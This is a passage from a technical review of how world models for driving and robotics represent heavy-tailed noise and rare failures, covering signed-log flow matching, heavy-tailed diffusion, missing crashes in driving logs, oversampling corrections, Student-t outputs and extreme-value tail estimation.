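φ(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|).

Ordinary flow matching then learns the distribution of the transformed data, and the inverse, sign(y)(e^|y| − 1), maps each generated value y back to the original scale. If P(X > x) is close to C x^(−α), then P(φ(X) > y) is close to C e^(−αy), so a power law becomes an exponential tail. The formula for φ doesn't contain α, so the method uses a Hill estimate only to decide which components to transform. It leaves a component unchanged if its estimated index is 4 or more.

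This method does not produce an exact power law, although Pachebat describes it as circumventing the Lipschitz barrier because the exponential in the inverse lies outside the network. A power law would require the network's output to have an exponential tail before the inverse transform, but a network that grows at most linearly turns Gaussian noise into an output with a tail no heavier than Gaussian. After the inverse transform, the tail is at most lognormal, as with COMET flows.

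The signed-log scale gives the network a much easier map to learn. In the wall example, the slope of the ideal map rises from 0.63 at the centre to 1.15 at 10σ and 1.6 at 50σ, whereas on the original scale it reaches 81. If the network learns the map up to 10σ and continues in a straight line, its probability at 50σ is 2.8 times too low, compared with 140,000 times on the original scale. The lognormal tail is still too thin further out, and at 1,000σ the probability is about 4,000 times too low.

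The units matter because φ hardly changes values much smaller than 1. If σ is 2 cm and the data are logged in metres, a 20σ disturbance is 0.4, which φ reduces only to 0.34. A modeller should therefore first divide the residuals by their typical size. Pachebat suggests a version with an adjustable scale but did not use it in the main experiments. The inverse transform also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 on the log scale changes a 50σ prediction by about 5σ.

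The benchmark has 144 configurations, combining three families of dependence between components, three strengths of dependence, four dimensions from 10 to 100 and four tail indices from 1.5 to 2.5. In each one, 70% of the components have power-law tails and the rest are Gaussian. Pachebat trained every method 20 times per configuration on 10,000 samples. The table gives the share of runs with a tail error above 1, for two of the three families. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance generated values would have to move to match the real ones.

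| Method | Index 1.5, 10 dimensions | Index 1.5, 100 dimensions | Index 2, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching with signed log | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| gTAF | 8% | 59% | 33% |
| TTF | 32% | 46% | 12% |
| TTFfix | 58% | 54% | 4% |

The signed log is clearly the most reliable method in 100 dimensions, though gTAF did better in 10 dimensions with the heaviest tail. The abstract reports "zero severe divergences" across 2,880 runs, but that count appears to use a much looser threshold. The only definition of divergence in the paper is an error above 1,000.

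The benchmark doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the logarithm, because all three rivals are normalising flows and the comparison includes no flow-matching model without the transform. TTF was also more accurate on the Gaussian components. On real financial returns with an estimated tail index of 3.7, the signed log only matched the best rival. Its advantage may therefore be smaller for disturbances like those in the wall example than for the very heavy tails in the benchmark.

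### Does heavy-tailed noise help?

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, question whether models should use heavy-tailed noise at all. They split the error of a generated distribution into two parts. The initialisation error comes from starting generation from a convenient noise distribution instead of the exact distribution of the noised data. The training error comes from learning the denoising process imperfectly.

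For a Gaussian diffusion model and for DLPM, they derive upper bounds of the form

Gaussian: (training error) + T^(−1/2)

DLPM: T × (training error per step) + e^(−cT),

where c is a positive constant. T is the length of the noising process in the first bound and the number of steps in the second. DLPM has a much smaller initialisation error when T is large, but each extra step adds training error. The best T therefore grows only like the logarithm of the number of training samples.

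These bounds explain how heavy-tailed noise could fail to help, but they don't prove that DLPM is worse. They rest on different assumptions, and the fast e^(−cT) term comes from DLPM's noise schedule, not its heavy tails. Both bounds measure error by total variation, the largest absolute difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As with the approximation theorems for mixtures, this error can be small even when the tail is badly wrong.

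Cherkaoui and colleagues compared DLPM and t-EDM with three Gaussian methods, including plain flow matching. They used two artificial 150-dimensional datasets with a tail index of 1.7, hourly rainfall at 150 eastern and 150 western US cities, and US wildfire sizes. Training sets had 20,000 to 25,000 samples. To test the tails, they compared how often real and generated values exceeded a series of high thresholds.

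Heavy-tailed noise did not consistently improve results. The Gaussian methods were competitive up to the threshold that 1% of real values exceed, and on the artificial data they beat the heavy-tailed methods even at the 0.01% threshold. DLPM recovered the tail of eastern rainfall much better than the tails of the artificial datasets. Both heavy-tailed models captured the wildfire sizes well, but that dataset has only one dimension. Plain flow matching fit the data notably well overall.

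They also ran the heavy-tailed models with every network weight set to zero. On the artificial data, the trained t-EDM had almost the same tail error as its zero-weight copy. Its tail therefore came mostly from the noise and the sampling procedure, so a good tail score does not necessarily mean that a model has learned when large values occur or which components they affect.

Which model fit better also depended on the amount of data per dimension. With up to 1,000 training samples, a Gaussian diffusion model fit better overall than DLPM in 5, 30 and 50 dimensions. With 10,000 samples, DLPM fit better in 5 and 30 dimensions but still worse in 50.

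Cherkaoui and colleagues also trained the models on photographs in which some kinds of object were up to ten times rarer than others. They measured how often each model produced recognisable examples of the 20 rarest kinds, as a percentage of the rate in real images. The best Gaussian model reached 56%, plain flow matching 21%, DLPM 11% and t-EDM 6%. The larger noise values that DLPM and t-EDM draw do not by themselves make a model produce rare kinds of object.

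The results conflict less than they appear to. Cherkaoui and colleagues tested heavy-tailed noise that passes through the network, which Hickling and Prangle had argued makes learning harder, whereas Pachebat keeps the noise Gaussian and restores the large values afterwards. The Gaussian models' good results at moderate thresholds are also consistent with the Lipschitz theorem, which concerns the far tail.

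Moving the tail out of the network can't fully explain the signed log's success, because TTF does this too and had large errors in 46% of the hardest runs. Part of the success may come from flow matching itself, which did well without any transform in the experiments of Cherkaoui and colleagues. Training flow matching with and without the signed log on the same data would settle this, but neither paper reports this comparison.

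The disagreement over t-EDM on weather data is harder to resolve. Pandey and colleagues tested it on high-resolution weather fields. Cherkaoui and colleagues tested it on rainfall at selected cities, using a small network, one value of ν for every dataset and one final training run per model. Better tuning might have changed their result.

For a world model, the evidence favours Gaussian noise with a transform on the output, especially when the state has many dimensions. Student-t noise is still reasonable when the state consists of a few physical quantities and the log is long. Most of these experiments generate samples without conditioning on a state and action. The conditional weather forecasts of Pandey and colleagues come closest to a transition distribution.

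### Categorical latents and binned outputs

Some world models predict categories instead of transforming continuous noise. The best known is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Its encoder turns each observation into a set of categorical variables, typically 32 with 32 classes each. A recurrent network uses its memory of earlier steps and actions to predict the probability of every class at the next step. The model then simulates that step by drawing one class for each variable.

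A categorical distribution assumes no tail shape. With enough data, it can learn that a class occurs once in 10,000 steps without fitting a curve through the other classes. But a finite set of classes allows only a finite number of predictions from any state, so the predicted distribution has bounded range. If the log contains no disturbance beyond 10σ, the training loss does not reward learning a combination of classes that represents a 50σ disturbance.

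Rare modes can also disappear because the model draws the 32 variables independently, given its memory. Suppose a failure changes three variables together and happens once in 10,000 steps. Even if the model gives each of the three changes the right probability, it draws all three together only once in 10¹² steps. The encoder can avoid this by representing the failure in a single variable, but training does little to encourage this when the failure is rare in the log.

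DreamerV3 also uses the signed log, under the name symlog, and computes squared error on this scale for sensor readings. This keeps large readings from dominating training, but it also reduces the penalty for large misses. Predicting 0 when the true value is 20 gives a loss of 400 under ordinary squared error and about 9 on the log scale.

DreamerV3 predicts rewards and long-run returns as probabilities over bins spaced evenly from −20 to 20 on a signed-log scale. The outermost bins correspond to about ±485 million, so the range is rarely a limit in practice. The model then averages over the bins, so a small chance of disaster affects the result only through this average.

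To keep any class from getting a probability near zero, DreamerV3 mixes the network's output q with a uniform distribution:

p = 0.99 q + 0.01/32.

Every class therefore has a probability of at least 0.0003. This minimum is meant to stabilise training, because the loss jumps when a class that was given a near-zero probability occurs. It also guarantees that the model occasionally generates unusual classes, but at a rate unrelated to how often the corresponding events happen.

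Suppose one variable represented the vehicle's displacement in 32 bins, each 0.5σ wide, from −8σ to 8σ. The six bins beyond 5σ on the wall's side would have a combined probability of at least 0.0019. This minimum happens to be about right for the fat-tailed disturbances, where the true probability is 0.0016. If the disturbances were Gaussian, it would be 6,500 times the true probability.

In DreamerV3 itself, the classes are learned codes with no such simple meaning. If a failure requires three particular classes at once, the floor guarantees a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Yet in more than a quarter of imagined steps, at least one of the 32 variables takes its class from the uniform part.

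Several newer world models predict continuous values again. DIAMOND, from *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), generates game images with a diffusion model, partly because discrete latents can lose small visual details that matter to the agent. Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces DreamerV3's categorical latents with continuous ones and generates them with a form of flow matching. These models have no uniform component that sets a minimum probability for rare outcomes, and the Lipschitz theorem is relevant again because they generate samples from Gaussian noise.

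## Failures that the training data leave out

Every output distribution described so far, from a single Gaussian to a set of categories, is fitted to a log of what happened. If the log contains no failures, a more flexible distribution only fits the same incomplete record more closely. Logs lack failures because they are too short, because people step in before accidents happen, and because competent controllers stay away from danger. More driving of the same kind solves only the first of these problems.

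### Why logs lack failures

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) shows how rare failures can be. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and had 18 collisions and minor contacts. At an average of 25 miles an hour and ten time steps a second, that is one such event in about 490 million time steps.

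The log also contains fewer collisions than the software would have had alone, because operators sometimes took over. Whenever one did, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and how other road users would have responded. Contact occurred in 29 of these simulations, less than 0.1% of the takeovers.

| Type of contact | Happened | Found only in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
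| Angled (turning or crossing traffic) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

An operator can do little about a driver who hits the car from behind, so rear-end collisions stay in the log. Angled collisions almost disappear from it, making up 6% of actual contacts but 32% of actual and simulated contacts combined. Ten times as many miles with operators on board would give the same distorted mix. The count of 29 simulated contacts is an estimate because it depends on Waymo's models of human reactions, which produce a single response to each situation.

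The third kind of failure is missing because good drivers seldom brake late or pull out into a small gap, so their logs contain few examples of what follows. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is worse for a planner than for a passive forecaster because the planner picks the candidate action with the highest predicted value. It therefore tends to choose unfamiliar actions whose value the model overestimates.

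### What a perfect fit learns

Suppose a vehicle drives round a bend 100,000 times, and the road is icy on 1,000 of those passes. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it slides on half of the icy passes and on none of the dry ones, so the risk of keeping speed is 0.5%. The cameras don't show the ice, but a safety operator notices it and brakes on 90% of the icy passes. The log then contains

- 99,000 dry passes at unchanged speed, with no slides;
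- 900 icy passes with braking;
- 100 icy passes at unchanged speed, with 50 slides.

A model that fits this log perfectly estimates the probability of a slide when keeping speed at 0.05% (50 of 99,100 passes). That is a tenth of the true rate, and a longer log doesn't correct the error.

The error arises because the logged action contains information about the ice. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state that, in general, conditioning on an action gives the effect of choosing it only if the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. A planner that keeps its speed has not checked for ice, so the 0.5% figure applies to it.

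If someone had recorded when the road was icy, an engineer could correct the estimate. The operator kept speed on only one icy pass in ten, so the engineer would count each of those passes ten times. This gives the correct figure of 500 slides in 100,000 passes. The correction would fail if the operator had braked on every icy pass, because the data would contain no slides to count.

In that case, the log doesn't determine the answer at all. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for a simple case. Let the logged action always be the same function g of the context x, as with a controller that never varies its behaviour. For any predictor f(x, a), define

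h(x) = f(x, g(x)),

which ignores the action it is given. At every logged step a equals g(x), so f and h make the same prediction and have the same loss. Training on this log therefore gives a model no reason to predict different outcomes for different actions.

A trained network may still do better than h, because it can carry over what it learned in related situations. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a robot world model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as missed grasps after small changes to the actions. These examples show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens.

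Other models predict safe outcomes for actions that should fail. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes driving models that erase a pedestrian from the predicted scene when given a path toward one, and turn grass into asphalt when given a path across a lawn. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on the failures of robot policies and found substantial gaps in how well the models reproduced the errors and the conditions that cause them.

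### A test on 100 real accidents

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured this optimism on real crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) attributes it to survivorship bias in ordinary driving logs, where recordings of risky situations almost always end safely.

The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the filming car crashes. They gave each world model a single frame and the car's actual path over the next 25 frames, about four seconds. The model had to generate the video, including the movements of everyone else on the road. Annotators then judged whether each generated video contained a collision, without seeing which model had produced it.

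Two of the models, Vista and GEM, were existing driving models. The third was the researchers' own "neutral world model", which they trained on 7,700 routine clips from the nuScenes dataset and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash. Its training loss also gives extra weight to the parts of the image that show other road users.

Half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9% of the scenes, GEM in 12% and the neutral model in 86%. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–16% for Vista and 78–92% for the neutral model, so chance can't explain the difference.

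The researchers sorted the crash-free videos by how the crash was avoided:

- the filming car left the path it had been given, for example by stopping;
- the gap stopped closing, because the vehicles moved at similar speeds or the scene froze;
- the other road user changed speed or direction;
- the other road user faded out of view.

The first was the most common for both Vista and GEM, and the first two together accounted for nearly two thirds of their scenes. A car that leaves its path is especially misleading for a planner, because the model predicts the result of braking when the planner's input was to drive on.

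A model could also score well on this test by predicting crashes everywhere. To check for this, the researchers ran all three models on 50 safe clips from MM-AU, which look like the accident footage. The neutral model generated a false collision in 8% of them, against 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 routine nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. The neutral model therefore responds to the situation on the road and not just to the look of dashcam footage. With only 50 clips, though, its underlying rate of false collisions could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

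The accident videos may not explain the whole improvement. The neutral model's training and test crashes come from the same collection, while the researchers used Vista and GEM as released. The models also differ in design and training loss. Retraining the neutral model without the crash clips would separate these effects, but the study doesn't report doing this.

The accident videos also have a selection bias, because every one ends in a crash. Many other scenes look just as dangerous as these do two seconds before the crash but end safely, so a correct model should generate a collision in only some cases. The researchers generated one video per input, which isn't enough to estimate the probability a model assigns to a crash in a particular scene.

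### Choosing between two trajectories

The same study tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. On the driving benchmark NAVSIM, the researchers picked 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. A world model generated a video of each policy's trajectory, and a formula rated the videos for safety, progress and comfort. The trajectories chosen with Vista averaged 0.637 on the benchmark, and those chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better trajectory would have averaged 0.959.

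Choosing by coin toss would give an average score between 0.48 and 0.58, so Vista was only somewhat better than chance. The scores imply that Vista picked the better trajectory in roughly 60–65% of scenes, and that the neutral model did so in roughly 75–80%. These scenes are much harder than ordinary driving, where both policies usually succeed.

The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that they pulled across the road on a cart. From six runs they took 30 moments before the dummy began to cross and 30 after. At each moment, the world models had to choose between driving on and braking, and the human driver's choice counted as correct. Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly all 30 times and the neutral model 27 times. The neutral model's three errors were all choices to brake just before the dummy moved. During the crossing, the neutral model chose to brake all 30 times,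 but Vista did so only nine times.

Neither model had trained on footage from this van, so the result is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond MM-AU. But moments from the same run are not independent, the van was moving at only 2–4 metres per second, and the models never controlled it. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video, which is far too slow for use on the road.

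### Other sources of failures

Accident footage shows real consequences, but usually from a single camera and without a record of the driver's actions. The Wisconsin researchers had to estimate each car's path from the video. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing side and rear views so that dashcam videos can train multi-camera driving policies. In simulated tests on rare situations, one policy's collision rate fell from 59% to 11% after fine-tuning on ordinary driving, and to zero when the fine-tuning also included rare events. The percentages correspond to only about 18 scenes, so the drop from 11% to zero is a difference of two collisions.

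Engineers can also cause failures on purpose. Xu and colleagues took successful robot demonstrations, changed the actions from some point onwards (by opening the gripper early, for instance), and ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a real arm. They then fine-tuned existing world models on both the failures and the runs that still succeeded. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failing action sequences that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to 30%. On a real arm, it fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30, counting a prediction as a success if the predicted image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

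Part of the improvement in simulation came from the model predicting failure more often overall. The share of successful runs that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failing sequences as successes, but also 99% of successful ones as failures. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure the gap between the average ratings of successful and failing actions, which rose from 0.003 to 0.282 on the first set of tasks.

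The source of the failures also mattered. In a separate comparison, 140 staged failures produced a gap of 0.124, while 140 failures from the robot's own policy produced a gap of 0.014. A staged failure begins with the same actions as a successful run, so comparing the two shows which change caused the failure. The two sets also differed in failure type and timing, which may explain part of the result.

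Researchers can stage a dropped cup but not a motorway crash, so driving researchers stage their failures in simulators. Qu and colleagues run half-trained driving agents and scripted disturbances until something goes wrong, then label every state along the way with the action an expert policy would have taken. *WorldGuide* (2026) also uses half-trained policies, because their mistakes tend to lie close to the boundary between success and failure. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to real robot demonstrations to train a model that evaluates policies.

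A simulator can run the same scene under several actions, which removes the problem with the icy bend. But its skids and impacts are only as realistic as its physics, and its scenes are repetitive. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) simulated collisions by disturbing either the car itself or one nearby. It found the range of traffic scenes too narrow and added hand-checked videos from a generative model.

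Synthetic scenes offer more variety, but whoever creates them still has to supply the consequences. Yan and colleagues edit safe logs by steering the recorded car towards a barrier, a pedestrian or another vehicle, then recalculate the surroundings from the new path. Everything else moves as it did in the original log. The edited logs can teach a model that obstacles don't vanish, but they contain no information about how people react or what happens after impact.

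Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, used a generative model to make 500 clips of trucks carrying trees and added them to 50,000 real clips. The share of such trucks that a detector found rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary objects stayed the same. This is strong evidence that synthetic data can teach a detector to recognise a rare object, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can teach rare dynamics, because a generator trained on safe driving may produce emergencies that also end safely.

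### Oversampling and importance weights

All these remedies change how often failures appear in the training data, and therefore how often the model predicts them. Let r be the true probability of failure for a given state and action. If the training set makes failures k times as common relative to ordinary steps, a perfect fit learns

r̃ = kr / (kr + 1 − r).

In other words, oversampling multiplies the odds of failure, r/(1 − r), by k.

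At the rare-mode example's rate of one failure in 10,000 steps, a log of a million steps contains 100 failures. If an engineer repeats these failures until they make up 41% of the training samples, the share of crash clips in the neutral model's training, the odds of drawing a failure rise from 0.0001 to 0.69, so k is about 6,950. If the risk varies from place to place, the model learns the following.

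| True risk per step | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.6% |

The probabilities are far too high, but their order is still correct if k is the same in every situation. If k varies, the order can be wrong too. For example, if most of the added accidents happened at junctions, the model will overestimate the risk at junctions compared with motorways.

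Importance weights correct this by multiplying each sample's loss by its true frequency divided by its frequency in training. Here a failure gets the weight 0.0001/0.41 = 0.00024 and an ordinary step gets 0.9999/0.59 = 1.69. In a batch with 41 failures and 59 ordinary steps, the failures have a total weight of 0.01 and the ordinary steps a total of 100, so the model again learns a risk of one in 10,000. In general, if q is the sampling distribution and p the true one,

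Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · loss(x),

which is the ordinary training loss.

On average, weighted training optimizes the same objective as training on the original log, including the tiny reward for getting failures right. But learning is steadier because nearly every batch contains some failures, whereas only about one in 100 ordinary batches of 100 steps contains any.

An engineer can instead train on the oversampled data without weights and correct the result afterwards:

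r = r̃ / (r̃ + k(1 − r̃)).

This turns 41% back into 0.01%. The conversion is easy with a model that outputs a probability of failure, such as a mixture with a separate failure component. A video model doesn't output that probability, so the engineer has to generate many videos and count the crashes. At 23 seconds each, 1,000 videos from the neutral model would take more than six hours for a single situation.

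Both corrections require the true failure rate. A collection of accident videos can't provide it because nobody knows how many miles were driven safely for each accident. The rate has to come from a record of all driving, such as Waymo's, and is uncertain when failures are few. No weight can restore an outcome that is missing from the data, because q(x) is then zero.

### When the frequency matters

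Some uses only require a model to recognise danger. A planner that compares two paths through the same scene only has to rank them by risk, and oversampling preserves that ranking if k is the same for both. An engineer who wants to test a driving policy on a skid needs a realistic skid, however rare skids are. A safety filter can also work with inflated risk estimates if someone sets its threshold on held-out cases.

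The frequency matters when the controller weighs danger against something else. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as waiting behind a parked van. The car should wait only if the risk of passing exceeds one in 1,000, or 0.1%. If the true risk is one in a million, it should pass, but the oversampled model predicts 0.7%, so the car waits indefinitely.

Chance constraints need the frequency too, and so does a simulator that estimates how often a finished policy will crash. Even the low false-collision rates in the Wisconsin study are too coarse for that purpose. A model that generated a false collision in 1% of routine four-second clips would predict nine crashes an hour. Waymo's cars had about one every 5,000 hours at 25 miles an hour, including simulated contacts. The researchers would have needed to generate millions of clips, instead of 100, to confirm a rate that low.

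## Student-t outputs, extreme-value tails and conservative bounds

Adding failures to the log helps only if the model's output distribution can represent them. In most of the models described so far, the modeller chose the distribution's shape for other reasons, and the far tail is a side effect. A modeller can instead choose the tail deliberately, by replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution or by fitting a separate model to everything above a high threshold. Satellite navigation engineers look for a tail at least as heavy as the true one, even if it fits the data less closely.

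### The Student-t density and its gradient

A network with a Student-t output predicts a centre μ and a scale τ for each component of the next state. The degrees of freedom ν can be a third output or a fixed setting. With r = s′ − μ, the density is

p_θ(s′|s,a) = (c_ν/τ) · [1 + r²/(ντ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2),

where c_ν = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2)√(πν)) makes the total probability 1 and Γ is the gamma function. The tail index is ν. The standard deviation is τ√(ν/(ν−2)) if ν is above 2, and infinite otherwise. The NLL for one logged step is

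ln τ + ((ν+1)/2) · ln[1 + r²/(ντ²)] − ln c_ν,

and its gradients are

with respect to μ: −(ν+1) r / (ντ² + r²)

with respect to ln τ: 1 − (ν+1) r² / (ντ² + r²).

For the vehicle beside the wall, ν is 3 and ντ² is 1, so a disturbance of size r pulls on the predicted centre with strength 4r/(1 + r²). The pull is 2 at 1σ, 0.4 at 10σ and 0.2 at 20σ. Under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, it would be 1, 10 and 20. The gradient for the scale also levels off at −3, whereas a Gaussian's would reach −399 at 20σ. A single very large gust therefore hardly changes the fitted centre or width, but the predicted distribution keeps its power-law tail.

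### Robust training and tail estimation

Statisticians have long used this shrinking gradient to stop bad data points from spoiling a fit. ν then controls how strongly training discounts large residuals, and a modeller can choose whichever value trains best. Most recent work with Student-t losses chooses ν this way, but a safety constraint needs ν to be the tail index of the real disturbances.

Zhou and colleagues trained robot policies that predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, with one Student-t scale for the whole chunk. If a chunk contains d numbers in total, their loss multiplies the Gaussian gradient by

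w = (ν + d) / (ν + ‖r‖²/τ²).

They set ν = 4d because this gave the highest success rates on three datasets. On a simulated humanoid benchmark, a fine-tuned policy succeeded 36% of the time with squared error, 42% with flow matching and 50% with the Student-t loss. Across eight training losses, those with higher likelihood tended to give higher success rates.

These results support using the loss to train policies, but they don't test its tail. For the humanoid benchmark, Zhou and colleagues analysed chunks of 232 numbers, for which their rule gives ν = 928. At that value, the distribution of each number is almost Gaussian, with less than a fifth more probability beyond five standard deviations than a Gaussian has. The robot also acts only on the predicted actions, not the predicted scale. Zhou and colleagues state that they have not connected prediction errors to control failures.

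In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) tested Student-t outputs in Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They fixed ν at 5 in every experiment, after comparing five values on 3,000 points with Gaussian noise. The value 2 did very badly in that comparison, but this is weak evidence against heavy tails because their formula for the scale, τ = σ̂√((ν−2)/ν) + 0.00001, makes the predicted width almost zero when ν is 2.

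In tests by Hsia and colleagues, a Student-t output with ν = 5 usually predicted better than a Gaussian, even when the noise was Gaussian or skewed. The Gaussian did better on some small samples and often had a lower squared error when the noise was lognormal. They measured squared and absolute error, training time, and a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. They found no visible effect on calibration, and in an example using German electricity demand, the Student-t model gave narrower intervals. None of these measurements shows whether the Student-t model predicts rare events at the right rate.

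*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) also uses a Student-t output in a transition model, to help simulated robots explore. It uses a mixture of ten Student-t distributions for predictions that ignore the action. The network learns ν but can't set it below 2, so that the variance exists. Kobayashi chose the distribution because it is fast to calculate and allows data from other modes to be treated as outliers. This is convenient for exploration, but a safety model that did the same could dismiss a skid as an outlier, since a skid is also data from another mode.

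### A wrong ν barely changes the loss

Suppose a modeller fixes ν at 5 for the wall example, where the true value is 3, and lets training choose the scale. The best scale is then 0.65σ, and the tail probabilities are as follows.

| Distance to wall | True probability per step | Student-t with ν = 5 | True value ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 0.0016 | 0.00029 | 6 |
| 10σ | 0.00021 | 0.000010 | 20 |
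| 20σ | 0.000026 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 80 |
| 50σ | 0.0000017 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 |

This is far better than the Gaussian, which was wrong by a factor of 5,600 at 5σ. But the average NLL is only 0.009 higher than with the correct ν, so an engineer comparing loss curves could easily miss an 80-fold error at 20σ.

Learning ν from the log works well if the disturbances follow a Student-t distribution. In the wall example, 1,000 steps determine ν to within about 0.3 (one standard error), because the formula ties the shape of the tail to the shape of everyday disturbances. About 60% of the information about ν comes from disturbances smaller than 5σ, so if their distribution isn't shaped like a Student-t, the estimate can miss the true tail index. A log that mixes Gaussian noise from asphalt and gravel can produce a low ν even though the noise from each surface has thin tails. If everyday noise is Gaussian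 and a violent gust arrives once in several thousand steps, the estimate can be too high.

### A separate model above a threshold

The alternative is to fit the tail using only large residuals. In the mid-1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that for nearly all common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a threshold u approach a generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) as u rises. Under a GPD, the probability that an exceedance goes at least y beyond the threshold is

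P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β is a scale and ξ is the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/β), and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite point.

A spliced model uses an ordinary density b(x) up to the threshold and the GPD above it. Let B(u) be the probability that the ordinary model gives to values below u, and let ζ be the share of real values above u. The density is

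p(x) = (1 − ζ) · b(x)/B(u) for x ≤ u

p(x) = (ζ/β) · [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ − 1) for x > u,

and the probability of going beyond a distant limit x is ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ). For a world model, a modeller can fit it in these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict μ(s,a) and σ(s,a).
2. Compute the standardised residuals (s′ − μ)/σ on held-out steps, because a large network can make its training residuals too small.
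3. Choose a threshold u and count the k residuals above it out of n, which gives ζ = k/n.
4. Find the ξ and β that minimise the average of ln β + (1 + 1/ξ) ln(1 + ξy/β) over the k excesses y.
5. Repeat for the lower tail if large errors in that direction matter.

The ordinary model can be a Gaussian or a mixture, since it now affects the tail only through μ and σ. The combined density usually jumps at u. This doesn't affect the tail probabilities, but it can disturb a planner that follows gradients of the density.

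Large residuals can cluster in time. If a tyre slides for ten steps, the log contains ten large residuals from a single event, and treating them as independent makes the tail estimate look more certain than it is. The usual remedy is to group nearby exceedances and keep only the largest from each group. The simulator then needs a separate model of how long such events last.

### The Hill estimator and the choice of threshold

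If the tail is a power law above u, then ln(X/u) for the values above u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Bruce Hill's estimator, published in 1975, simply averages these logarithms. Sort the values from largest to smallest, use the (k+1)-th largest as the threshold, and compute

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summing over the k largest values.

The estimated tail index is α̂ = 1/ξ̂, with a standard error of about α̂/√k. The estimated probability of exceeding a distant limit x is (k/n)(x/X₍ₖ₊₁₎)^(−α̂).

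Take a log of 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, from the wall example, and use the 100 largest disturbances towards the wall. The threshold is about 2.6σ and the logarithms average about 0.356, so the estimated tail index is 2.8 with a standard error of 0.28. For a wall at 20σ, the estimated probability is

0.01 × (20/2.62)^(−2.81) ≈ 0.000033 per step,

or 1.2 crossings an hour. The true rate is 0.95. Allowing two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 4 crossings an hour.

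The estimate depends heavily on k.

| Values used (k) | Threshold | Typical estimate of α | Estimated probability beyond 20σ | Chance error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95σ | 2.1 | 0.00015 | factor of 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.6σ | 2.8 | 0.000033 | factor of 3 |
| 10 | 5.9σ | 3.0 | 0.000027 | factor of 11 |

The true probability is 0.000026. With k = 1,000, the estimate looks precise but is almost six times too high, because ordinary disturbances around 1σ don't follow the power law. With k = 10, it is right on average, but the estimate from any one log can be off by a factor of ten.

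Modellers usually fit the tail at many thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimated shape stays stable. Another check uses the average excess over the threshold u. Under a GPD with ξ below 1, this average is linear in u with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), which is 0.5 in the wall example. Both checks require judgment because the plots become noisy at high thresholds, where the theory is most accurate. Modellers can at least report the results for several thresholds.

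The Hill estimator assumes a power law and always returns a positive ξ. Applied to 10,000 Gaussian values with k = 100, it gives a tail index of about 8, although a Gaussian has no power-law tail. The GPD fit doesn't assume a power law, but its estimate of ξ is much less precise. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.13 with 100 exceedances, compared with 0.036 for the Hill estimator.

In the wall example, the GPD fit typically gives ξ = 0.31 and β = 0.97σ, and a probability of 0.000024 at 20σ, which is very close to the true value. But if ξ varies by two standard errors and β adjusts to match, that probability ranges from 0.00000015 to 0.0001. The 17-minute log is therefore compatible with anything from four crossings an hour to about one every eight days. Assuming a power law narrows this range considerably, so an engineer who does so should have a reason other than the log.

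### Physical limits

One objection to power-law tails is that no physical disturbance can be infinite. A motor has a maximum torque, and no gust will push a vehicle sideways at the speed of sound. A GPD with a negative ξ represents such a limit, and its tail ends at

u + β/|ξ|.

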